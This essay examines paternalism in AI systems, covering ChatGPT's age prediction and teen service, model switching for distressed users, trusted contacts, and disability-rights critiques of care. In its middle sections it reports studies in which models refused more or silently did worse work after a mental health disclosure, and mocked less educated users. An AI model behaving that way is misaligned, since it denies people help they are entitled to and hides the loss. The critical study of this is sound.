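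In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would always have "a fast, simple way" to restore full access. In November, adults whom a new age prediction had moved to the restricted version could verify their age at any time, but other users had to check whether their account offered the option, and a bug in the mobile apps showed the verification button to people who couldn't use it. The opposite mistake is harder for a family to correct. If the system wrongly moves a teenager to an adult account, OpenAI lets only the teenager verify her age, so her parents have to persuade her to give up the adult version.

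### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for users aged 13 to 17. On August 18, 2026, the company launched a fuller version of its service for teens, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version automatically applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18.

The model must not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model should not call itself a friend either. These limits are easy to defend even for older teenagers, because they restrict how the product presents itself and leave teenagers free to talk to it. These users also get break reminders more often than adults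 do.

Other features limit the teenager more directly. ChatGPT is unavailable during Quiet Hours, which either she or a parent with a linked account can set. If she sets them, she is carrying out her own plan, while parents who set them are using ordinary parental authority, which most families relax between 13 and 17. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, linked parents can't read her conversations, but the company may notify them in limited cases where it detects a serious risk. OpenAI has added notifications about eating disorders.

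The Study Hours setting starts new chats in a tutoring mode that offers hints and questions instead of answers. Researchers at a child-safety organisation tested it for the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. A button labelled "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of replies to a 13-year-old's account with Study Hours on, and in 90% of replies to a 17-year-old's account using the tutoring mode. Users could also leave the mode by deleting a short prefix from their message. The institute treats the button as a way to avoid learning, while OpenAI says it gives teenagers agency.

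Each view seems right for a different age, but OpenAI puts 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds in the same service. A reminder she can overrule gives a 17-year-old about as much supervision as she needs, while a 13-year-old who can undo a parent's decision with the backspace key gets less than she needs.

### What other companies do

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* found that Google was the only one of five major chatbot providers to let children under 13 use its product, and that it required a parent's consent through a supervised account. The other four, including OpenAI, ban them. A parent knows how old the child is, so nobody has to infer it from mentions of bedtimes or homework, and adults don't have to prove their age. But a supervised account protects only children whose parents set one up, and only while they use it.

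For the same study, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. They posed as users of various ages, with spelling to match, and asked the chatbots to guess their age. When a simulated child had stated an age or school year, the guesses were 93–99% accurate. When the chatbots had only indirect clues, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked a child, although every company's policy barred children under 13 from the ordinary service. Some insisted that the user wasn't a child but still replied with emojis and slang.

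The researchers call this "willful ignorance", and American law gives companies a motive for it. The federal children's privacy law applies to general services once they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data, so a company may hope to avoid the law's duties by never acting when its chatbot infers that a user is a child. OpenAI introduced age prediction when the audit was nearly over, and the audit concerned younger children, so it doesn't show how well that system works.

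### The arithmetic of a wrong guess

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors. Its system restricts any account it flags as a minor's. It correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults, so it restricts 90 minors and 45 adults and misses 10 minors. A third of the people it restricts are adults, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of adults.

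Such a system typically gives each account a score, and the company chooses the score above which it applies restrictions. Raising this threshold means fewer adults are restricted by mistake, but more children are missed. The table uses invented figures to compare a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Evidence needed to flag an account | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged | Minors missed |
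|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70 | 9 | 11% | 30 |
| Moderate | 90 | 45 | 33% | 10 |
| Slight | 98 | 135 | 58% | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from strong to moderate evidence flags 20 more minors but also takes normal service away from 36 more adults, fewer than two for each extra minor. Lowering it again flags only eight more minors and another 90 adults, about eleven for each extra minor. The share of flagged users who are adults also depends on the mix of users. If just 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the moderate threshold would flag 18 minors and 49 adults, so nearly three quarters of the people restricted would be adults.

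Whether eleven adults per minor is too many depends on how much harm each mistake does. A missed 13-year-old may come to no harm, or may get instructions for hurting herself. A wrongly flagged adult usually has to use a more restricted assistant for a day and take a selfie to verify her age, so a company can reasonably accept a good many false alarms. But if the verification page won't open for her, or she has good reason not to show her face to a stranger's software, a false alarm does more harm, and the company should want stronger evidence before it restricts anyone. A cautious threshold is therefore justified partly by adults having a reliable way to get the restrictions lifted.

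Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age-prediction system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. That is close to the invented 10%, but ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18, according to The Decoder. At the same error rate, 12 million of them would be in the adult service. There seems to be no public rate for adults classed as minors. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users in all, so each percentage point would affect roughly nine million adults.

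The institute's testers had worse results than 12%. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that over a week they used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account switched to the teenage service. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark about how people develop "at 13", but the accounts stayed classified as adult. A few test accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate, and a week may be too short for signals such as patterns of use to emerge. But adjusting the threshold is unlikely to help if the system ignores a user who says she is 13.

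### The case that protection is too weak

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. In an article written before the tests, it had supported the idea of a separate teenage service, calling age-appropriate versions the right direction. Its main complaint is that parents will trust protections that don't work.

Crisis support is the most serious example. Psychiatrists decided in advance which test prompts called for a crisis resource. Fowler reports that on those prompts, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the August launch and 23% after it, while referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. It did more often encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual role play. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two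 rounds of testing, which weakens the before-and-after comparison, but the rates were worryingly low in both rounds.

Testers also created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, in which simulated teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI later told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That delay probably explains some of the missing alerts, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, it takes money from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps editorial independence.

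State governments have taken similar complaints to court. Florida sued first, in June 2026, accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. These suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled in August.

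The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. Oregon followed on November 17 with a claim for $2.035 billion, which the Oregon Department of Justice announced in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). The state also wants stronger safeguards, OPB reports in *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

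No court has yet ruled on these allegations, which rest largely on consumer protection law. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) describes a complaint that OpenAI hurt children and deceived adults. A company could partly answer a deception charge by admitting what its safeguards miss, without restricting anyone further. But a company facing claims of this size has a strong incentive to restrict more, since wrongly flagging an adult is much less likely to prompt a state lawsuit than missing a child.

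### The case that it reaches too far

Adults began complaining soon after age prediction arrived. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users stuck in the teenage service who thought proving their age would invade their privacy. Their situation fits Gerald Dworkin's idea of impure paternalism well, because the company interferes with them to protect other people. It is reasonable to ask them to accept some inconvenience, as adults do when a shop asks for identification. But age prediction also involves the company analyzing how they use the product, while a shop assistant only glances at a card and returns it.

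Tech Policy Press argues that age prediction in general depends on analysing behaviour in ways that come close to surveillance, but that collecting less data makes the predictions less accurate, so they may miss younger teenagers. An adult can stop OpenAI from predicting her age by verifying it with Persona, but she then accepts another kind of scrutiny. Biometric Update objects to the language used for this remedy, which presents a biometric check as a simple selfie.

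The institute wants ChatGPT limited to adults until the protections work, which would increase this burden and be much more paternalistic than the service it criticises. The limit would mean little if users could still get in by typing a false birth date, so Fowler suggests stronger age checks before anyone gets access. Every adult might then have to show their face or a document, and a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT to understand her chemistry course would lose it entirely.

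Teenagers face a different risk, which is losing access to information they need. Suppose a 16-year-old wants to know how emergency contraception works, or whether what he feels about other boys is normal, and can't ask at home. OpenAI's list of reduced content covers sexual role play and doesn't mention sexual health, so under that list he should get an answer. But a cautious model might treat anything about sex as unsafe once it classifies him as a minor. An adult restricted by mistake can lift the restriction by proving their age, but he can't, because he really is a minor. A good test of the teenage service would therefore count both the appropriate questions it fails to answer and the harmful ones it answers.

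Alerts to parents are the hardest case. One of the institute's simulated users, Amara, is a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father. A tester writing as Amara told ChatGPT that her dad would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counted the missing alerts as a failure, and for many families it would be a terrible one. But an alert might put a real girl in Amara's position in more danger. A school counsellor who heard this would still have to act, but would look for an adult other than the father.

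## Are adults who seem vulnerable helped less?

A teenager in ChatGPT's restricted service can expect to leave it at 18, but an adult who tells an assistant about a mental health condition may be treated as vulnerable indefinitely, especially if the assistant remembers what users say. Suppose Daniel, an office worker with bipolar disorder, mentions his diagnosis when he asks about the side effects of lithium. A month later, he asks the same assistant to compare three suppliers' prices. His diagnosis has nothing to do with the prices, so he should get the same help as anyone else.

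### Labels and situations

Many people would call Daniel vulnerable, but bioethicists disagree about what follows from that. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, named whole groups as vulnerable, including racial minorities, poor people and the very sick. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reviews the objections to such labels. Researchers who equate vulnerability with difficulty in giving consent may leave a group out of their studies because that seems safer. Doctors then know less about treating pregnant women or people with mental illnesses, and those patients get worse care. The list of labels has also grown to cover nearly everyone, so it is little help in working out what a particular person needs.

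Rogers and colleagues prefer to classify vulnerability by its source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people. Everyone has it, but its degree varies with age and health. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances. A family whose house floods may need help for a few weeks if they are insured and live in a rich country, or for years if they are poor and get no support. Either kind can be a risk or a current problem. Daniel always has some risk of a manic episode, but on most days he isn't having one.

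Their third kind, *pathogenic* vulnerability, comes from abusive relationships, unjust institutions or attempts to help that backfire. In 2007 an inquiry into child sexual abuse in Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory recommended measures that involved local people. The federal government instead declared an emergency, suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act and restricted how Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments. Some communities welcomed some of the measures, and many received more resources. But Rogers and colleagues argue that the policy also exposed families to more legal penalties and official intrusion into their homes, often with little evidence that this protected children.

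They still think others have a duty to protect vulnerable people, in ways that support those people's ability to run their own lives wherever possible. They say the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable makes unwarranted paternalism more likely because it neglects this support.

### What this means for an assistant

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply these ideas to assistants that speak warmly and remember their users. They oppose restricting everyone, because some isolated people benefit from such conversations, but they also oppose special rules for listed groups. They imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for older, ill and isolated people conflict, a system that applies the strictest rule will restrict this person most, while one that applies the first rule it matches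 will protect them arbitrarily. Someone in no listed group may get no protection.

They propose that assistants respond to "vulnerability situations", and they describe five. Each combines the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the user's developing relationship with the system and the product's design.

| Situation | What can go wrong | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
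| Physical | Soothing words delay urgent help | Interrupt in an emergency, but don't send crisis messages routinely to someone with a long-term condition |
| Emotional | Endless reassurance feeds the distress | Acknowledge the feeling without amplifying it |
| Cognitive | Agreement seems to confirm a false belief | Put accuracy ahead of agreement |
| Autonomy | The user hands over decisions, or someone is coercing the user | Keep the alternatives visible |
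| Relational | Attachment to the assistant crowds out other people | Avoid claims of special intimacy and encourage human contact |

Xu and colleagues still treat membership of a group as a reason to look more closely, but they write that "situations determine what to do". They give age more weight because a child may learn odd expectations of relationships from thousands of conversations, even if no single one looks dangerous. For all users, they want the assistant to infer no more than it needs for its reply, let its assessments expire, allow users to dispute them, and keep any intervention proportionate and reversible. Under this approach, Daniel's diagnosis would not affect his supplier comparison.

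The approach is attractive, but some of its parts conflict. An assistant can notice a growing attachment only by comparing conversations over time, which is hard if its assessments expire. Users are supposed to be able to dispute an assessment, yet Xu and colleagues also warn that a person's agreement doesn't prove that a decision is really their own. An assistant could use that warning to dismiss Daniel's objections. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by asking the assistant to treat users' accounts of themselves as evidence, not symptoms. They also admit that current systems can't reliably meet their requirements.

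*Please Reach Out* (2026) examines when models refer users who disclose a mental health symptom to professional help. The researchers added context that made the disclosures more ambiguous, such as presenting them as fiction or having the user reject a referral. Most models' referral rates still varied with the severity of the symptom, but the added context also changed the rates in ways the researchers think may make the models less safe. This is some evidence that models can respond to more than a label, at least in conversations about mental health.

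### One sentence about mental health

The best evidence on tasks like Daniel's supplier comparison comes from *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim gave eight models the 176 tasks in AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents will use tools to carry out malicious jobs, along with harmless versions of those tasks. Each model attempted them under three conditions: with no biography; after a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels; and after the same biography with the added sentence "I have a mental health condition."

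Another model, GPT-4o, scored how fully each agent completed the task. The table gives average scores on the harmless tasks, with refusal rates in brackets.

| Model | No biography | Plain biography | Biography with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% (11.4% refused) | 55.7% (15.3%) | 51.9% (15.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% (27.8%) | 50.7% (38.1%) | 44.6% (46.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% (19.3%) | 54.6% (27.8%) | 51.4% (32.4%) |

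Most of the fall in these three models' scores came from the plain biography. It accounts for 6.6 of the 10.4 points that GPT-5.2 lost, and about 9 of the 15 that Claude Opus 4.5 lost. This is odd, because reading novels doesn't make a task riskier. The extra text may have distracted the models from the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed. It lost about 3 points with the plain biography and another 5 with the disclosure, and its refusals rose from 11.4% to 13.1% and then 15.9%.

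Average scores on harmless tasks were lower with the disclosure than with the plain biography in all eight models, by between 0.7 and 6.2 points. Testing eight models raises the chance that one or two will seem to change by luck, so Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. After that correction, the effect wasn't reliable in any model. The drop in all eight suggests a small real effect, although the results aren't independent, since every model saw the same tasks and the same disclosure.

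A follow-up with three models replaced the disclosure with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability". Neither sentence reliably changed the scores on harmless tasks, whereas the mental health sentence reliably lowered them for DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these two drops are the same size as in the main experiment, and they count as reliable here because the statistical correction covers three models instead of eight. When Yildirim compared the health disclosures directly, the only reliable difference on harmless tasks was that DeepSeek scored lower with the mental health sentence than with the chronic illness one. So the follow-up is only weak evidence that models respond to mental illness in particular.

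The results also don't show why a model would respond this way. It may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful, which would be a kind of differential protection. Or it may have picked up the common stereotype that people with mental illnesses are dangerous, and be protecting other people from Daniel. Yildirim does not claim that stigma caused the effect. Models also tended to refuse harmful tasks more often with the disclosure (GPT-5.2's refusals rose from 52.8% to 59.1%), which either explanation could account for.

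Some of the lost help may be hard for users to notice. GPT-5.2 scored 10.4 points lower with the full biography than with none, but its refusal rate was only 4.5 points higher, so refusals probably don't explain the whole drop. Daniel could get a worse comparison of his suppliers than a colleague would, and never know it.

The experiment has limits. Real assistants may store a diagnosis in memory and retrieve it only when it seems relevant. Claude Opus 4.5 also refused more than a quarter of the test tasks even without a biography, and many harmless office tasks look less suspicious than these. Still, a general-purpose agent has no good reason to do worse work for someone because of one sentence about a diagnosis.

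### Users who seem less educated

An earlier experiment found much larger differences in one model. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with short biographies that varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than when given no biography.

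Claude Opus also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. The other two models refused under 2% in both cases. Reading the refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of those to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. Others told the user that a question lay outside their "life experiences" in a small village, and that the model didn't want to mislead them. Not wanting to mislead the user is a protective reason, but it rests on the kind of doubt about someone's competence that Quong objects to.

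These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because much newer models have replaced the three that were tested. The results may also be exaggerated, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, because the biographies were caricatures. Language models wrote most of them, and few people introduce themselves like this before asking a science question.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) examines whether less fluent English leads to worse replies. Prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary received more proficient replies, but prompts with better grammar and mechanics received slightly less proficient ones. The paper measures how well the replies are written, which matters if someone wants help with a job application, but not whether models still talk down to people. Repeating the 2024 test on current models, with realistic messages, would help to settle that.

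### Switching the model

Developers also deliberately treat some adults differently. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to send messages showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. The Decoder reported that users got no other notice.

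In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes a paying subscriber who complained of "silent overrides", and notes that users could not turn the switching off. When OpenAI held a question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1, users said that venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons could trigger the switching, according to The Decoder. One asked why the company was "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users". Others had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and found the changes disruptive. Reddit posters are unusually keen users, so we can't tell from their complaints how often the system misfired.

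OpenAI had reason to worry about GPT-4o, the model many users wanted back. It was warm and tended to mirror a user's mood, and The Decoder mentions reports that it may have assisted suicides. Someone in crisis might well be safer with a different model. But if the system wrongly guesses that a user complaining about their boss is in crisis, that user loses the model they chose and may not find out.

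OpenAI soon began sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give people help faster, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%, judged by OpenAI's own standard. About four months after launching its general router, OpenAI withdrew it for free users and those on the $5 plan, which also ended the switching of models for distressed users on those plans. The Decoder cites a report that slow answers had been reducing daily use, and adds that reasoning models cost more to run. OpenAI justified the change by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests.

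Commercial motives may have played a part, but improving the default model is still the better remedy if it works, because everyone gets a careful reply when they need one without first being identified as fragile.

### Telling someone the user trusts

Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name one person for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems at serious risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the contact must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring later finds a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The alert gives the general reason but no part of the chat. OpenAI justifies the feature by saying that social connection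 is among the most important protections against suicide.

This respects the user's judgment much better than the hidden switch did, because the user agrees to the intervention in advance. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, staff review a conversation for this purpose only after the user has received the warning, and the user can remove the contact at any time. An adult with a violent partner can choose someone else or nobody, an option the simulated teenager Amara didn't have with her father.

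Users still have reasons to refuse. NDTV suggests that some will see an alert as a breach of the one place where they felt safe to talk. The sample alert also includes an instruction to call emergency services if the contact fears for the user's immediate safety, so it could still lead to a police visit for someone who dreads one. The feature also doesn't help people who have nobody to name, some of whom may need help most.

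Advance consent also leaves open what to do if someone tries to withdraw it while in distress. Suppose Daniel names his sister while he is well, then receives the warning on a terrible night and wants to remove her. Letting him do so respects what he wants now but may defeat the purpose of having named her. The fairest solution would be to ask him, when he names her, how he would want such a request handled.

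### When extra protection becomes worse service

A company might defend giving somewhat worse service to people with mental health conditions by pointing out that they face higher risks on average. That can justify more care when the condition affects how dangerous a request is. If Daniel asks how much lithium is too much, his history and his reasons for asking matter a lot. But the higher average risk doesn't justify giving him a worse price comparison, because bipolar disorder doesn't make a price comparison dangerous.

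His diagnosis could also matter when a request looks ordinary. Suppose he says that he hasn't slept for four nights, feels wonderful and wants help moving his savings into a restaurant by tomorrow. The assistant should mention that this might be the start of an episode, because of what he has just said, and suggest that he call his doctor or his sister before he moves any money. It could still help him with a business plan. If he had written only that he was thinking of opening a restaurant, bringing up his illness would be insulting.

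Developers can look for worse service by sending the same request with and without a disclosure, as Yildirim did, and asking clinicians and people with the condition whether the condition justifies any difference in the replies. They should compare the quality of the work as well as count refusals. An occasional mistaken warning may be acceptable for the sake of catching an emergency, but a small loss of quality on every task would repeatedly affect the same people. A misclassified adult can fix the problem by proving her age, but Daniel can't correct anything because he does have the condition.

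But he can stop mentioning it. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders described confiding in assistants because they expected no stigma and didn't want to burden their families. If they learn that honesty gets them worse help, they will have a good reason to keep quiet. Daniel might then ask which painkiller to take for a bad back without mentioning his lithium, and the assistant might recommend ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to dangerous levels.

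## What did disabled people object to in care, and what follows for AI assistance?

Daniel can keep his diagnosis from an assistant, but a woman who needs someone to lift her out of bed can't keep much from that person, and she may have little say over who comes or when. In the 1970s and 1980s disabled people organised against this kind of help, and many came to reject the word "care" itself. In *Helpful*, Shakespeare (2000) quotes Richard Wood, who directed the British Council of Disabled People: "Disabled people have never demanded or asked for care!"

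Wood thought "care" had become a tool for managing disabled people's lives, and he wanted policy to rest on choice and control instead. He was not rejecting help with washing or eating.

### Independence as control over help

Rehabilitation services used to measure independence by whether someone could dress herself or make a cup of tea. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) reports that for Judy Heumann, a founder of the independent living movement, independence instead meant "being able to make independent decisions". On this view, a woman who spends two hours dressing alone and misses work is less independent than one who pays somebody to dress her in ten minutes.

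The practical result was personal assistance, in which a disabled person receives money, hires her own helpers and tells them what to do. The British government planned to spend £5 million on its first Independent Living Fund, but demand was far greater than it expected. By the time the fund closed in 1992, it had a budget of £97 million and supported 18,000 people. Before she got flexible assistance, Sian Vasey relied on district nurses, volunteers, family and friends. She called that life "a panicky wilderness of stifling dependencies".

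Disabled people who could choose their helpers often avoided trained ones. Shakespeare cites research by Jenny Morris, a disabled feminist writer, who found that they preferred assistants with few or no qualifications, because nurses and former carers had fixed ideas and didn't listen. Laura Hershey, an activist in Colorado, objected to a state rule that paid only for nursing assistants with 80 hours of training. New attendants sometimes told her that the way they had been taught to get her into her wheelchair was better than the one she had worked out. Tronto's account of paternalism begins with carers who know more than the receiver about how to meet a need, but Hershey often knew more than her attendants about how to meet hers.

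Shakespeare supports the model but describes its drawbacks. Vasey found it laborious to organise a rota and hard to take a holiday or think of moving house. British law classed assistants who worked in the home as domestic servants, so limits on working hours didn't protect them, and few had pensions or job security. Many older people in one set of focus groups didn't want to become employers, although those who had tried it were more positive, and none of the participants thought older people should be barred from it.

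### Why kindness was not enough

The British movement also changed what "disability" meant. Morris (2001), in *Impairment and disability*, uses "impairment" for what a body or mind can't do, and "disability" for the barriers and prejudice that people with impairments face. She illustrates the difference with a government survey that asked disabled people what complaint made it difficult for them to hold or turn things. Someone might answer "arthritis". The sociologist Mike Oliver rewrote the question to ask which defects in the design of jars, bottles and tins caused the difficulty, so the answer might instead be "the lids".

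If barriers are the problem, more kindness may not help much. Suppose a shop has three steps at its door, and the staff cheerfully carry a customer's wheelchair up them every week. She still has to ask each time, wait until they are free and be pleasant about it. A ramp would spare her all of this, however the staff felt about her.

The philosopher Anita Silvers objected to care ethics on similar grounds. In *Reconciling Equality to Difference* (1995), she argued that replacing equality with caring or trust would repeat the repression of already marginalised people. Shakespeare quotes her warning that it "threatens an even more oppressive paternalism". One of her reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Disability*, was that only the helper can choose what form help takes, because someone who needs help and refuses what is offered may be left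 alone. According to *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* (2021), Silvers also thought that dependent people have to act incompetent and submissive to be sure of good treatment.

Silvers wanted an idea of equality that takes account of history, including the fact that people who could climb steps designed the buildings. She didn't want everyone treated identically either, since giving everyone the same steps excludes people who can't climb them.

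Morris keeps more of the language of care than Wood or Silvers does. She disagrees with Shakespeare's claim that disabled people's limitations do not differ in kind from anyone else's. She thinks some people's impairments put them at much greater risk of losing their rights, particularly if they rely on others for intimate tasks or don't use speech. She cites Julia Twigg's research on bathing, where one person is naked and frail and the other is clothed and strong. Morris would judge any care, whether it comes from a council, a paid assistant or a daughter, by its effect on human rights. To her, care is unethical if it doesn't enable someone to state an opinion, take part in decisions about their life and share in community life.

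Morris's best example is a young man who had lived at a residential school since he was four. His parents, teachers and care staff told her that he had no way of indicating yes or no. She saw him there interacting with nobody and sleeping for much of the day. He later moved back in with his parents and started at a day centre, where staff assumed that he had a right to communicate and looked for a way. When Morris visited, he was looking straight at people for yes and away for no, and he no longer slept during the day. The school had presumably fed and washed him competently for years, but because everyone believed he had nothing to say, nobody had a reason to check.

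### People who cannot give instructions

Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha doesn't speak, read or write, and needs help with everything she does. She loves music, bathing, good food and people. Kittay accepts much of the disability movement's complaint about intrusive care, but thinks its remedy leaves Sesha out. Sesha can't hire an assistant or explain how she wants to be lifted, and no ramp or anti-discrimination law will make her self-supporting. If the movement bases dignity on making one's own decisions, it may imply that she has less dignity.

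Kittay also argues that if the people who do the washing, dressing and toileting are merely the instruments of someone else's independence, one group has escaped oppression by imposing it on another. She doubts that anybody is as independent as the ideal suggests, since everyone begins life dependent and most people become dependent again when they are ill or old. She would rather have attentive, respectful relationships between unequal people than pretend that they are equals. She also thinks carers need a caring attitude, because without the openness it brings, they won't understand what the other person needs.

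A hostile reader could say that Nora had this attitude when she cancelled her father's lunches. In a later book, *Learning from My Daughter*, Kittay tries to rule out such cases by arguing that care is complete only when the receiver endorses it, explicitly or implicitly. By that definition, good care can't be paternalistic. Engster (2026) replies in *Does Care Need Completing?* that this standard neither reliably separates good care from bad nor effectively protects people against paternalistic abuse. Emil's case supports Engster, because Emil told Nora that cancelling was probably for the best. Engster prefers an objective standard of what is good for the person, combined with attentiveness, responsiveness and respect. Nora's decision would fail that standard, but it also gives carers a reason to overrule the receiver whenever they feel sure they know what is good for that person. Kittay's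 standard seems safer for Sesha, whose pleasure or distress may be the best evidence anyone has.

The health researcher Christine Kelly tries to keep both views. Kelly (2016) studied a programme in Ontario that gives disabled people cash to hire and manage their own workers, and talked to people who used it, developed it and worked under it. She found that care no longer defined everything about a disabled person's life, but people still gave and received it at certain times. In an earlier article, *Building Bridges with Accessible Care*, she started from her own "frien-tendant" relationship, in which she was both friend and attendant. She treated care as an unstable tension among several definitions, including care as a complex form of oppression. This describes well how such work can feel, but it gives less guidance to an attendant whose employer asks for something that she thinks will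 hurt him.

*Four Paradigm Cases* attributes much of the disagreement to the writers having different people in mind. Silvers is thinking of a physically disabled adult who could run her own life if others let her, while Kittay is thinking of someone who will always need others to act for her. So each may be right about the case she has in mind. Most people who type requests to an assistant are more like Hershey than Sesha, which favours taking instructions from them. But many people fall between the two, and neither model settles how much others may decide for them. A woman with early dementia, for example, may know exactly whom she wants to live with but be unable to follow a bank statement.

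### The dignity of risk

Running one's own life includes doing things that might go wrong. Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the language of the time), applied this to people with intellectual disabilities. He reported that Denmark and Sweden were becoming interested in letting them take a "fair and prudent share" of everyday risks, and he wanted the United States to do the same. He argued that shielding people from ordinary risks tends to harm their dignity and development, and that removing all risk also lowers them in other people's eyes.

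The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* describes the kind of services Perske was arguing against. They existed to protect, comfort and watch people, which sometimes helped them but could also smother them. The Australian organisation Family Advocacy quotes his conclusion that there can be "a dehumanising indignity in safety".

A man with an intellectual disability wants to take the bus to his job. Staff could drive him every day, which would be safer, but he would never learn the route. They could instead ride with him for a few weeks, then follow at a distance, and finally let him go alone with a phone and a card showing the address. He might still get off at the wrong stop. Perske's idea doesn't require staff to let him travel alone from the first day.

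The word "prudent" leaves room for argument, and a nervous manager can always find some risk imprudent. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a disability scholar who has returned to Perske's article, suggests where some of this nervousness comes from. Her *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk* (2022) calls for humility in medicine's predictions about patients, particularly disabled ones. Professionals who are too gloomy about what a disabled person's life will be like will also exaggerate what might go wrong when she tries something.

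### Supported decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. This means the law must recognise their decisions on matters such as contracts, money and medical treatment. The article also requires states to give them access to the support they need to make those decisions. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence.

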